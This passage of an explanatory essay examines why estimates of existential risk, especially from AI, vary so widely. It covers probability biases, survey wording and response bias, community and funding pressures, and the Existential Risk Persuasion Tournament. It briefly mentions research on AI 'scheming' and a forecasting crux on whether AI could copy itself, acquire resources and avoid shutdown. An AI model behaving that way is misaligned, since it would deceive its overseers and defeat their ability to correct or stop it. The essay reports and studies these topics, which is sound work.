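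Listing the causes, or "unpacking" the event, can correct that error or overcorrect it. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group put the chance of a natural cause at 58% on average. Another group's estimates added up to 73%: 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. A list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and draws attention to each one.

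Later experiments confirmed that listing typical causes of an event raises the total probability people give it, but in 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual causes could lower it. By analogy, people might give higher estimates when asked about extinction from "AI, engineered pandemics or anything else" than when asked about extinction alone, and lower estimates if the question mentioned exploding stars instead.

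### Scale, confidence and hindsight

Scope neglect mainly affects how much people care about a harm, and has less to do with how likely they think it is. Three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised what people would pay only fourfold. Later studies have often found more sensitivity to scale than the bird study, though responses usually still grow less than proportionally. If people also have trouble distinguishing the death of a tenth of humanity from the death of everyone, they might give the two events similar probabilities, overstating the probability of extinction or understating that of the lesser catastrophe.

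Overconfidence affects probability estimates more directly. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general knowledge questions. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did. In another study, people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. Experts are overconfident too. Seven prominent engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. They gave ranges meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none did.

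As an example, Yudkowsky says he once gave a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would be developed between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By 2008 he thought that claim was "complete gibberish".

He suggests that when an expert calls something a million to one without data or a well-tested model, the true odds may be more like 20 to 1, though he does not offer this as an exact conversion. Applying the rule to every such claim would give absurd results, since ten independent hazards at 20 to 1 would mean a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe. The experimental questions were also often hard. When later researchers picked questions at random, they found much less overconfidence in choices between two answers, though the ranges people gave were still too narrow.

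Overconfidence can make people overestimate danger as well as underestimate it. In one study, physicians examined 1,531 patients with a cough. They gave the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia an average probability of 88%, but fewer than 20% of them had it. An overconfident estimate of extinction risk can be too low or too high, depending on which outcome the person is too sure of.

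Hindsight bias makes events look more predictable once people know the outcome. In an experiment based on a legal case, participants had to find a city negligent if it could have foreseen a more than 10% chance that a blocked drawbridge would cause a flood. About 24% of those who did not know the outcome found the city negligent, compared with 57% of those who knew it had flooded. A 2004 review of 95 studies found that the bias is reliable but usually modest. Hindsight bias probably lowers estimates of the chance of catastrophe, since people who think past surprises were predictable will expect fewer in future. It could also make a nuclear crisis that ended peacefully seem safer than it was.

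Feelings about a technology can also affect risk estimates. Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power, and those who came to see larger benefits also came to see smaller risks, though they had been told nothing about risk. The effect was stronger when people had to answer quickly. This could lower the risk estimates of people who are excited about AI and raise those of people who dislike it. Yudkowsky recalls that he expected more good from AI than from any other technology and at first did not worry about it at all. After studying the subject in detail, he came to worry a great deal, though his view of the benefits stayed much the same.

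### Tests on questions about extinction

The clearest direct evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. FRI put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median answers fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. FRI then returned to the same pool of people with a different form of the question. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in *X* in a "1-in-*X*" chance of extinction.

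| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in *X*", after examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

No difference of opinion between groups of experts is nearly as large as this gap. But FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, and suspects that both versions of the question anchor people's answers. The phrase "one in" makes people think of lotteries and lightning strikes, while the percentages people meet in everyday life are nearly always between 1% and 100%.

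FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that when FRI repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of. Karger compares this with an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist and put the probability that AI would cause human extinction at about 15%. Some people may therefore mean only "unlikely" when they give a figure such as 15% or 1 in 30 million.

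The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies a risk of about 1 in 13,000 over the period to 2100. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that humanity is about 1,000 times safer than a typical mammal species, even with nuclear weapons and AI included. The 5% answer is too high for natural hazards alone, given how long humans have survived, but it could be right if new technologies are dangerous enough. As titotal points out, at least one of the two answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

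When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karger in 2024, FRI had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The estimates of people who work with probabilities, or who settled on a figure long ago, might move much less than the public's did. But even a small fraction of the effect would matter. A tenfold reduction would lower the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 3% to 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' estimate.

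AI Impacts has varied the wording of its questions to AI researchers, with smaller effects. In its 2023 survey, the general question about extinction or disempowerment had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another group answered a question about the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10% and their mean was 19.4%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern in 2022 and suggested that it might be due to chance or to the kind of thinking that produces the Linda result. A third version of the question added "within the next 100 years" and also had a median of 5%.

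Questions about timing showed a larger effect. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the 50% date for automating every occupation was 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. Estimates of the risk from AI this century could differ greatly depending on which date they use.

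All the extinction questions asked for percentages, so their similar medians don't show how AI researchers would have answered in the format that changed the public's estimates so much.

### Why are probabilities below 1% so hard to judge?

People have little practice with very small probabilities. Karger told 80,000 Hours that most things we encounter on a normal day are fairly common, and that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. People learn such differences slowly from experience. Someone who watched for 1,000 separate events, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would expect to see one happen but would have a 37% chance of seeing none. If each probability were 1 in 10,000, they would most likely see none.

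Specialists also have trouble estimating probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project that needed several thousand conditional probabilities from medical experts. Because oesophageal cancer is rare in the Netherlands, the experts found it hard or impossible to picture 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics. When they marked several probabilities on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. Asking them to compare the events with lotteries took too long and involved situations that were hard to imagine.

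Each way of writing a small probability has a drawback. Percentages below 1% need decimals, and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests frequencies such as "5 in 10,000" instead. It warns against comparing probabilities written as "1 in *X*", because some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500. Giving the same figure in two formats can help.

Random error may also push small probabilities upwards. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit, but sometimes miscount one. If the true probability is *p* and the chance of miscounting an example is *d*, the average estimate is

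*p* + *d*(1 − 2*p*)

With *d* at 2%, a true probability of 1 in 1,000 produces an average estimate of 2.1%, and a true probability of one in a million produces 2.0%. The two estimates are almost the same, and both are too high. The same formula also implies that people underestimate the probability of common events, so it could explain the results on causes of death even if newspaper coverage had no effect.

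The researchers tested the idea by asking people about the weather in Ireland, for example how likely a day was to be cold, windy, both, or at least one of the two. In probability theory, the first two answers must add up to the same total as the last two. If the idea is right, people's errors should cancel when one total is subtracted from the other, and on average they nearly did. But the formula may not apply to existential risk, because people have no past extinctions to recall as they do cold days.

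Some forecasters avoid small numbers by answering zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* examines four categories of forecast from the FRI tournament and finds between five and ten zeros in each, most of them from superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because a probability of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule. The forecasters probably meant something like "too small to bother with", which could be one in a million or one in a trillion.

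### Errors in both directions

Besides anchoring, titotal offers seven other reasons why estimates of existential risk vary so much, and describes them all as guesses. One is that nothing obvious limits the range of plausible estimates. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out ten people and 20 billion, but their estimate of the chance that bioterrorism will kill everyone could be wrong by far more than that without seeming absurd to them.

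He also thinks data often help less than people expect. He extended a curve fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years, but the answer could be 1,000 times lower if the curve bends slightly downward beyond the recorded attacks. His other reasons include invented numbers, errors that build up over several steps, familiar biases such as availability, and people's tendency to copy respected colleagues.

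He also suggests a "humility bias", which is almost the reverse of the overconfidence Yudkowsky warns about. People who know very little about an event may be reluctant to call it extremely unlikely, even when they have good reason to. He imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The man thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

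Both warnings can be right in different situations. An expert who relies on a complicated argument to claim odds of a million to one may be overlooking a flaw in it. But most specific disasters will not happen in any given year, and giving each of them a probability of a few per cent out of modesty would be a mistake. People disagree about which warning applies to AI. Some start with a very low probability because they see a takeover as one odd scenario among thousands, but others see it as a likely result of building machines more capable than people.

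Biases can raise or lower estimates of extinction risk, and nobody knows their net effect. A lack of remembered examples may lower an estimate, while a vivid scenario or a percentage scale may raise it. The experiments have not measured the size of these effects for extinction, except for the effect of answer format on the public's estimates, and they give no reason to expect the effects to cancel out. Multiplying a published estimate by a standard correction for bias would therefore be a guess. People can also easily find a bias to explain away any estimate they dislike. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who accuses an opponent of a psychological error should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong.

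### What training can do

Telling people about a bias often fails to correct it. In the drawbridge experiment, a third group was told about the flood and instructed to avoid hindsight bias, but 56% still found the city negligent. Instructions and payments have had little or no effect on anchoring.

Practice with feedback works better. Alpert and Raiffa scored one group's answers, explained calibration to them at length, and gave them new questions. The share of correct answers falling outside the group's 98% ranges fell from 34% to 19%, but well-calibrated ranges would have missed only 2%. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single session with a training game reduced several biases, including anchoring, by more than 30% at first and by more than 20% at least two months later, as measured by questions designed to reveal those biases.

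The strongest evidence on real forecasts comes from a series of tournaments that the US intelligence community funded from 2011. Participants forecast events in world politics, and most of the questions were resolved within months. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, less than an hour of training made people more accurate over the whole of each year. All forecasters improved with practice, but trained ones seemed to improve faster. A later analysis found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The questions rarely required forecasters to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

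Examples of known risks might help people estimate small probabilities. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Karger for 80,000 Hours, she guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger told her that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. By contrast, the examples in FRI's survey lowered people's estimates of extinction risk, and nobody could check whether the lower estimates were more accurate. Karger did not yet know whether such examples help on average. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about small probabilities produce more accurate answers than others, at least for events with records to check against, such as lightning deaths.

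## Do selection and incentives in the field bias its estimates?

Averaging a group's estimates cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most of the group shares. This matters because researchers have rarely asked a random sample of any population about extinction. They have asked people at a conference on catastrophes, people who publish AI papers, and people whose job is to prevent the event in question.

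### A figure from a conference

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in the blog series "Exaggerating the Risks" that leading estimates of existential risk are much higher than the evidence supports. One of the papers he examines is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's on bioweapons. Its highest estimate is a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction by 2100.

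That number appeared in a biosecurity journal, but it is the median answer from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 conference survey, not the result of a calculation about pathogens. The respondents came from many fields and had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophic risks, so they probably worried about those risks more than their colleagues who stayed at home.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie said openly where the 2% came from, and their other two methods gave much lower results. The figure becomes misleading when someone later cites it as the finding of a biosecurity study. Tracing the figure to its source shows that its support is weak, but the true risk could still be 2% or higher. Thorstad looks for exaggerated estimates, so his examples can't be used to judge how often estimates are too low.

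### Who answers the surveys of AI researchers?

AI Impacts avoided the conference problem by inviting everyone who had published at certain venues. But only 15% of those it contacted in 2023 took part, and a smaller share did in the next round. Low response rates are normal for large surveys of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. That analysis would predict a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Some medical journals nevertheless ask for at least 60%, because people who reply may differ from people who don't.

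In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, Paul Christiano worked out how much unequal response rates could affect the results. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about 18% of everyone invited, which Christiano rounded to 20%. With an overall response rate of 15%, that would mean a third of them replied, compared with 11% of the rest.

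A threefold difference in response rates would be large for an invitation that said little about the topic. Worried researchers could also have been less likely to reply than others. If they were half as likely, the share among everyone invited would be 57%. Without any assumption about the people who didn't reply, the survey shows only that the share is between 6% and 91%.

Other answers in the 2023 survey offer some indirect evidence that alarmed people did not dominate the sample. About 55% of those who answered one question thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38% chose a faster one and 35% a slower one. But these answers come from the same 15% who responded to the survey, so the size of any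 non-response bias is still unknown.

AI Impacts says it worked hard to limit nonresponse bias, and notes that a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. Paying participants may not help, since the response rate did not rise when AI Impacts tried offering $100.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics also object to the survey organizers' links to effective altruism. This movement tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and AI is one of its main concerns. Katja Grace, one of the organizers, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to cause extinction. The survey questions are public, so critics can check the wording for bias without knowing her beliefs.

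### Does a close community raise its own numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk may be systematically too high. They say that many of the people who produce the estimates became AI researchers because they believed AI could change the world, and that their colleagues keep reinforcing that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do great harm.

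Narayanan and Kapoor think the effect is stronger in the smaller community that works on AI safety, which they describe as an echo chamber where a high p(doom) seems to have become a sign of commitment to the cause. Forecasters select themselves slightly differently, since forecasting overlaps with effective altruism and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Election forecasters who shared a bias would find out after a few elections, but AI forecasters have no results to check their forecasts against.

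All of this is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure any of it. A more innocent explanation for selection is that people looked at the evidence, found it alarming and changed careers. We don't usually suspect volcanologists of overestimating the risk of eruptions just because they chose to study volcanoes. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. Thinking about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may think about it more.

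Selection may even remove worried people from some groups. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning that AI was becoming more dangerous. A survey of an AI company's current staff would miss people like him or Jacob Coxon.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside, because people use high estimates to justify restricting AI. This may be a fair way to assign the burden of proof in a policy debate, but an error in either direction matters to anyone who wants to know the probability.

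The most detailed study of the community, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It concludes that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In its opening example, a student joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on those forums. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study also noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

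This explains how a belief could spread and survive without much outside criticism, but it doesn't show how much anyone's estimate of the risk changed after they joined the field. To measure that, researchers could ask students for their estimates before and after a course on AI safety, and compare the changes with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

The critics are also subject to selection effects. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that policymakers who listen to people worried about speculative risks lose time for more tractable problems. Her study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. The issue's editors had looked for papers about power in AI that were hard to publish elsewhere, and its contributors reviewed one another's work. This doesn't discredit the study, but a reader who discounts safety researchers for being close-knit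 should treat their critics the same way.

Some evidence also suggests disagreement inside the community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally rejected the idea that safety work and work on more capable AI were mutually exclusive, yet predicted that their colleagues would accept it. People who adjust their opinions to fit in may therefore be conforming to a consensus that does not exist.

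Groupthink could affect the evidence as well as the opinions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago. They warn that people who are already worried may read too much into a model's behaviour, and that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers.

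### Money and motives

Much of the money for AI safety comes from a few donors. Transformer reports that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Federal agencies have shown little interest in the subject, so most organisations depend on donors who already consider the risk serious. A researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible might reasonably worry about getting another grant.

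Some recipients may know little about a funder's aims. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors saw this as an ordinary grant. She also said she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. Disclosure rules like those for research paid for by the tobacco industry would let readers judge such connections.

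Funders who believe in a risk sometimes also pay for disagreement. The Future Fund's essay contest, which Bates entered with his argument for a lower estimate, offered its largest prizes for arguments that would move the fund's estimates a long way in either direction. There is no comparison of researchers' estimates before and after they received a grant, or of estimates from successful and unsuccessful applicants.

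AI companies have reasons to play the risk down, since frightening research could alarm customers and regulators. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher described "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and come from one company.

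Yet companies can also gain from sounding alarmed. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" to describe executives who warn that AI could be catastrophic, then say they must build it quickly before someone less responsible does. Since a warning also advertises how powerful the product is, we can't infer from a company's commercial interest whether its employees' estimates are too high or too low.

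The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes about the interests behind predictions in her book *Prophecy* (2026). The columnist Tim Harford retells one of her stories, in which the astrologer of King Louis XI of France correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. The king suspected that the astrologer had either murdered her or could really foresee the future. He disliked both possibilities and planned to have the astrologer killed, but first asked him when his own death would come. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, so the king let him live.

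Harford lists other purposes that a prediction can serve, including making conversation, attracting attention and building a reputation. He suspects that exchanging p(doom) figures may be a way of avoiding serious discussion of AI, and he may be right about many of the people who do it. But an AI researcher's motive is not evidence about what AI will do. Such a motive is a good reason to ignore someone's bare assertion and ask for their evidence, which then has to be judged on its merits.

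### Pressures to play risks down

The best evidence that scientists understate a danger comes from climate research, where forecasts can be compared with what happened. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a 2013 paper in which Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists may systematically report lower risks to avoid seeming alarmist. They drew on studies showing that scientists had underpredicted at least some of the main effects of warming, but those studies can't show that fear of seeming alarmist was the cause.

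Scientists may also avoid studying the worst cases. Kemp and colleagues cite a text analysis of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that the reports gave warming of at least 3°C less coverage than its probability would justify. The analysis measured coverage, not anyone's estimate of the risk. A field can neglect a possibility without underrating its probability, although neglect leaves fewer studies from which to estimate it.

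Hellman admitted that, in his work on nuclear war, he had chosen his evidence to avoid appearing alarmist. In AI, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed people working on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young academic whose colleagues felt this way had good reason to keep quiet about a high estimate.

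Reputation should affect what people say in a confidential survey less than what they say in a signed article or a television interview, whether they are sceptics in a safety organisation or worried professors in a sceptical department. Comparing what the same people say publicly and anonymously would be a fairly cheap way to measure the pressure in both directions.

### *Democratising Risk*

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argue more broadly that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. They say this approach rests on three beliefs: that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have a duty to make sure we reach it, by exceptional means if necessary.

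Cremer and Kemp object that most people do not share these values, though the field often claims to speak for humanity. They also say the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the danger, and they worry that exceptional actions taken to prevent a catastrophe could also do harm.

The definition of existential risk directly affects the estimates. As an invented example, suppose two people assign the same probabilities to three mutually exclusive outcomes: 3% to extinction this century, 2% to a permanent collapse, and 4% to a future in which people live comfortably for millions of years but never develop much further. Even if they differ only in what they value, they can report different existential risks. Someone who counts the comfortable future as a tragic loss of potential will report 9%, while someone who would be perfectly happy with it will report 5%.

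Defenders of the field reply that people can worry about extinction without holding utopian beliefs. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that if a disaster might kill everyone within a few decades, ordinary concern for oneself and one's family is reason enough to prevent it. This argument works well for extinction but much less well for the wider category of lost potential, where Cremer and Kemp's criticism is strongest.

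When the paper came out, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. Some of the arguments were about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. Her account is evidence that people in the field feared the consequences of criticism, but it doesn't establish that funders would have punished anyone.

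A more diverse membership would help the field decide which outcomes count as catastrophes and what sacrifices are acceptable to avoid them. It is less clear that diversity would make the probabilities more accurate. The college graduates FRI questioned gave very different answers in different formats, so surveys of a wider range of people would still need a good method.

### Rewards for cautious research

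In his 2019 paper *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie is concerned more with how incentives affect the kind of research that gets done than with whether the estimates are too high or too low. Existential risks are complex and often without precedent, so he thinks the people who study them need to explore many different ideas and methods, including some that will probably fail. Present-day science tends to reward steady output on accepted questions instead. Currie calls a science "well-adapted" if its incentives suit the problem being studied, and he argues that we should change the incentives for research on existential risk.

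Some experimental evidence supports his general claim. In 2016 Kevin Boudreau and colleagues reported that medical researchers evaluating grant proposals gave lower scores to highly novel ones. Nobody has run the same experiment with proposals on existential risk.

AI safety researchers are already free of some of the incentives that Currie criticises. They often post their work online without waiting for peer review, and an article in Transformer describes quick, detailed discussions there that traditional venues seldom match. But the article also criticises the field for concentrating on a few topics. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of one of them, the study of AI models' internal workings, on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who don't need a journal's approval still need funding, and if most of it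 comes from donors with similar views, they may have as much reason as any other scientist to avoid unusual ideas.

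## Why do informed forecasters differ by orders of magnitude?

If researchers who share colleagues, forums and funders also share an error, comparing their estimates with those of well-informed outsiders might expose it. But when the two groups have answered different questions under different definitions, nobody can tell how far they disagree. To address this, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, giving both groups the same questions and time to argue about them.

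### The tournament

FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had made accurate forecasts on questions about the next year or two, such as who would win a foreign election. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Karger, who led the project with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, told 80,000 Hours that the team spent about six months on definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

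Superforecasters and experts first made their forecasts alone, then joined separate teams and revised their answers. FRI next merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, who debated and revised again. Finally, the teams saw one another's forecasts and could change their own once more. There were 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy. Everyone had to answer those about extinction and catastrophe, and each person also received a random selection of shorter-range questions on subjects such as AI progress. Participants wrote more than 5 million words explaining their forecasts.

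FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. It also paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Clancy treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, though he adds that they are not necessarily correct.

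The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These figures come from the full report, as quoted by readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part. Three superforecasters told him they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong. If these cases are typical, the gap between all experts and all superforecasters could be wider than the institute measured.

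### How large is the disagreement?

These are the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that hazard.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
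| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The two groups gave almost the same answer for the hazards with the best physical data (last row). This is evidence against Karger's earlier idea that the experts might be more worried about everything.

The forecasts for earlier dates differ by larger factors. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that AI experts gave a median probability of 0.02% that AI would cause extinction by 2030, while superforecasters gave 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. For 2050 the medians are 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of 37. But the gap in percentage points grows, from 0.02 in 2030 to 2.6 in 2100. All these forecasts date from October 2022 or earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the same people may think differently now.

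Medians also hide most of the disagreement, which titotal showed by plotting the individual forecasts on a logarithmic scale. The superforecasters' highest estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. The AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, apart from two much lower ones. The 15 experts on existential risk in general agreed most closely, but their estimates still differed by a factor of ten or more. The superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war or natural hazards.

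David Thorstad, who argues that the leading estimates are exaggerated, once put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at about 1 in 5 million. By titotal's count, at least a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters were more sceptical than that.

A factor of 100 billion overstates the disagreement for most purposes. One unusual answer at each end sets the range, and a logarithmic scale puts one in a trillion as far from one in a billion as 0.1% is from 100%, even though two people who gave those tiny values might behave identically. Half of the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less, so that half nearly agree on an ordinary percentage scale. The experts' range, from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, matters more because it includes people who think survival is almost assured and people who think it very unlikely.

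The group medians are more stable than the individual answers. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that for total extinction risk, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median was only about twice the lower end. This interval indicates roughly where the median would fall if FRI questioned another 88 similar people, not where the true risk probably lies.

### Months of argument

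Few people changed their minds during the tournament. The largest change Karger described was in forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100. Between the first, private forecasts and the final ones, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on the change. The test that makes it statistically significant treats people's forecasts as independent, which is doubtful after months of discussion, and news about AI during the tournament might have moved the experts even without that discussion.

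*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says this stubbornness is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, with little fear of soon being proved wrong about 2100, than if they were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

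Making extreme forecasts only for distant dates can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how much other people worry is harder to excuse, but forecasters can misjudge their colleagues without misjudging AI.

Some participants blamed the format. One described spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly. Another wanted video calls because they had never known anyone to change their mind in a comment thread. Karger watched some exchanges stall after an expert cited Ord's figures and a superforecaster answered that they were one philosopher's opinion.

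### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether poor discussion had caused the stalemate by giving a small group more time. They reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" domain experts. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and other members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. For eight weeks the 22 participants read, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

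The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that even these changes were not due to the arguments they had heard. FRI had chosen people because they disagreed, so we can infer little about opinion in general from the initial gap. But it is informative that the gap remained after eight weeks of work.

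Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the cause, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on the study disputed part of this, because the concerned group opened its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and the sceptics' summary of the concerned position omitted that claim. This omission was serious because people who start from that claim multiply probabilities of survival, while people who start from the opposite claim multiply probabilities of disaster.

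The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that a positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance.

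This explains why the sceptics did not expect to learn much from it. If their beliefs are consistent, today's 0.1% must equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

0.1% = (1% × 1%) + (99% × *x*)

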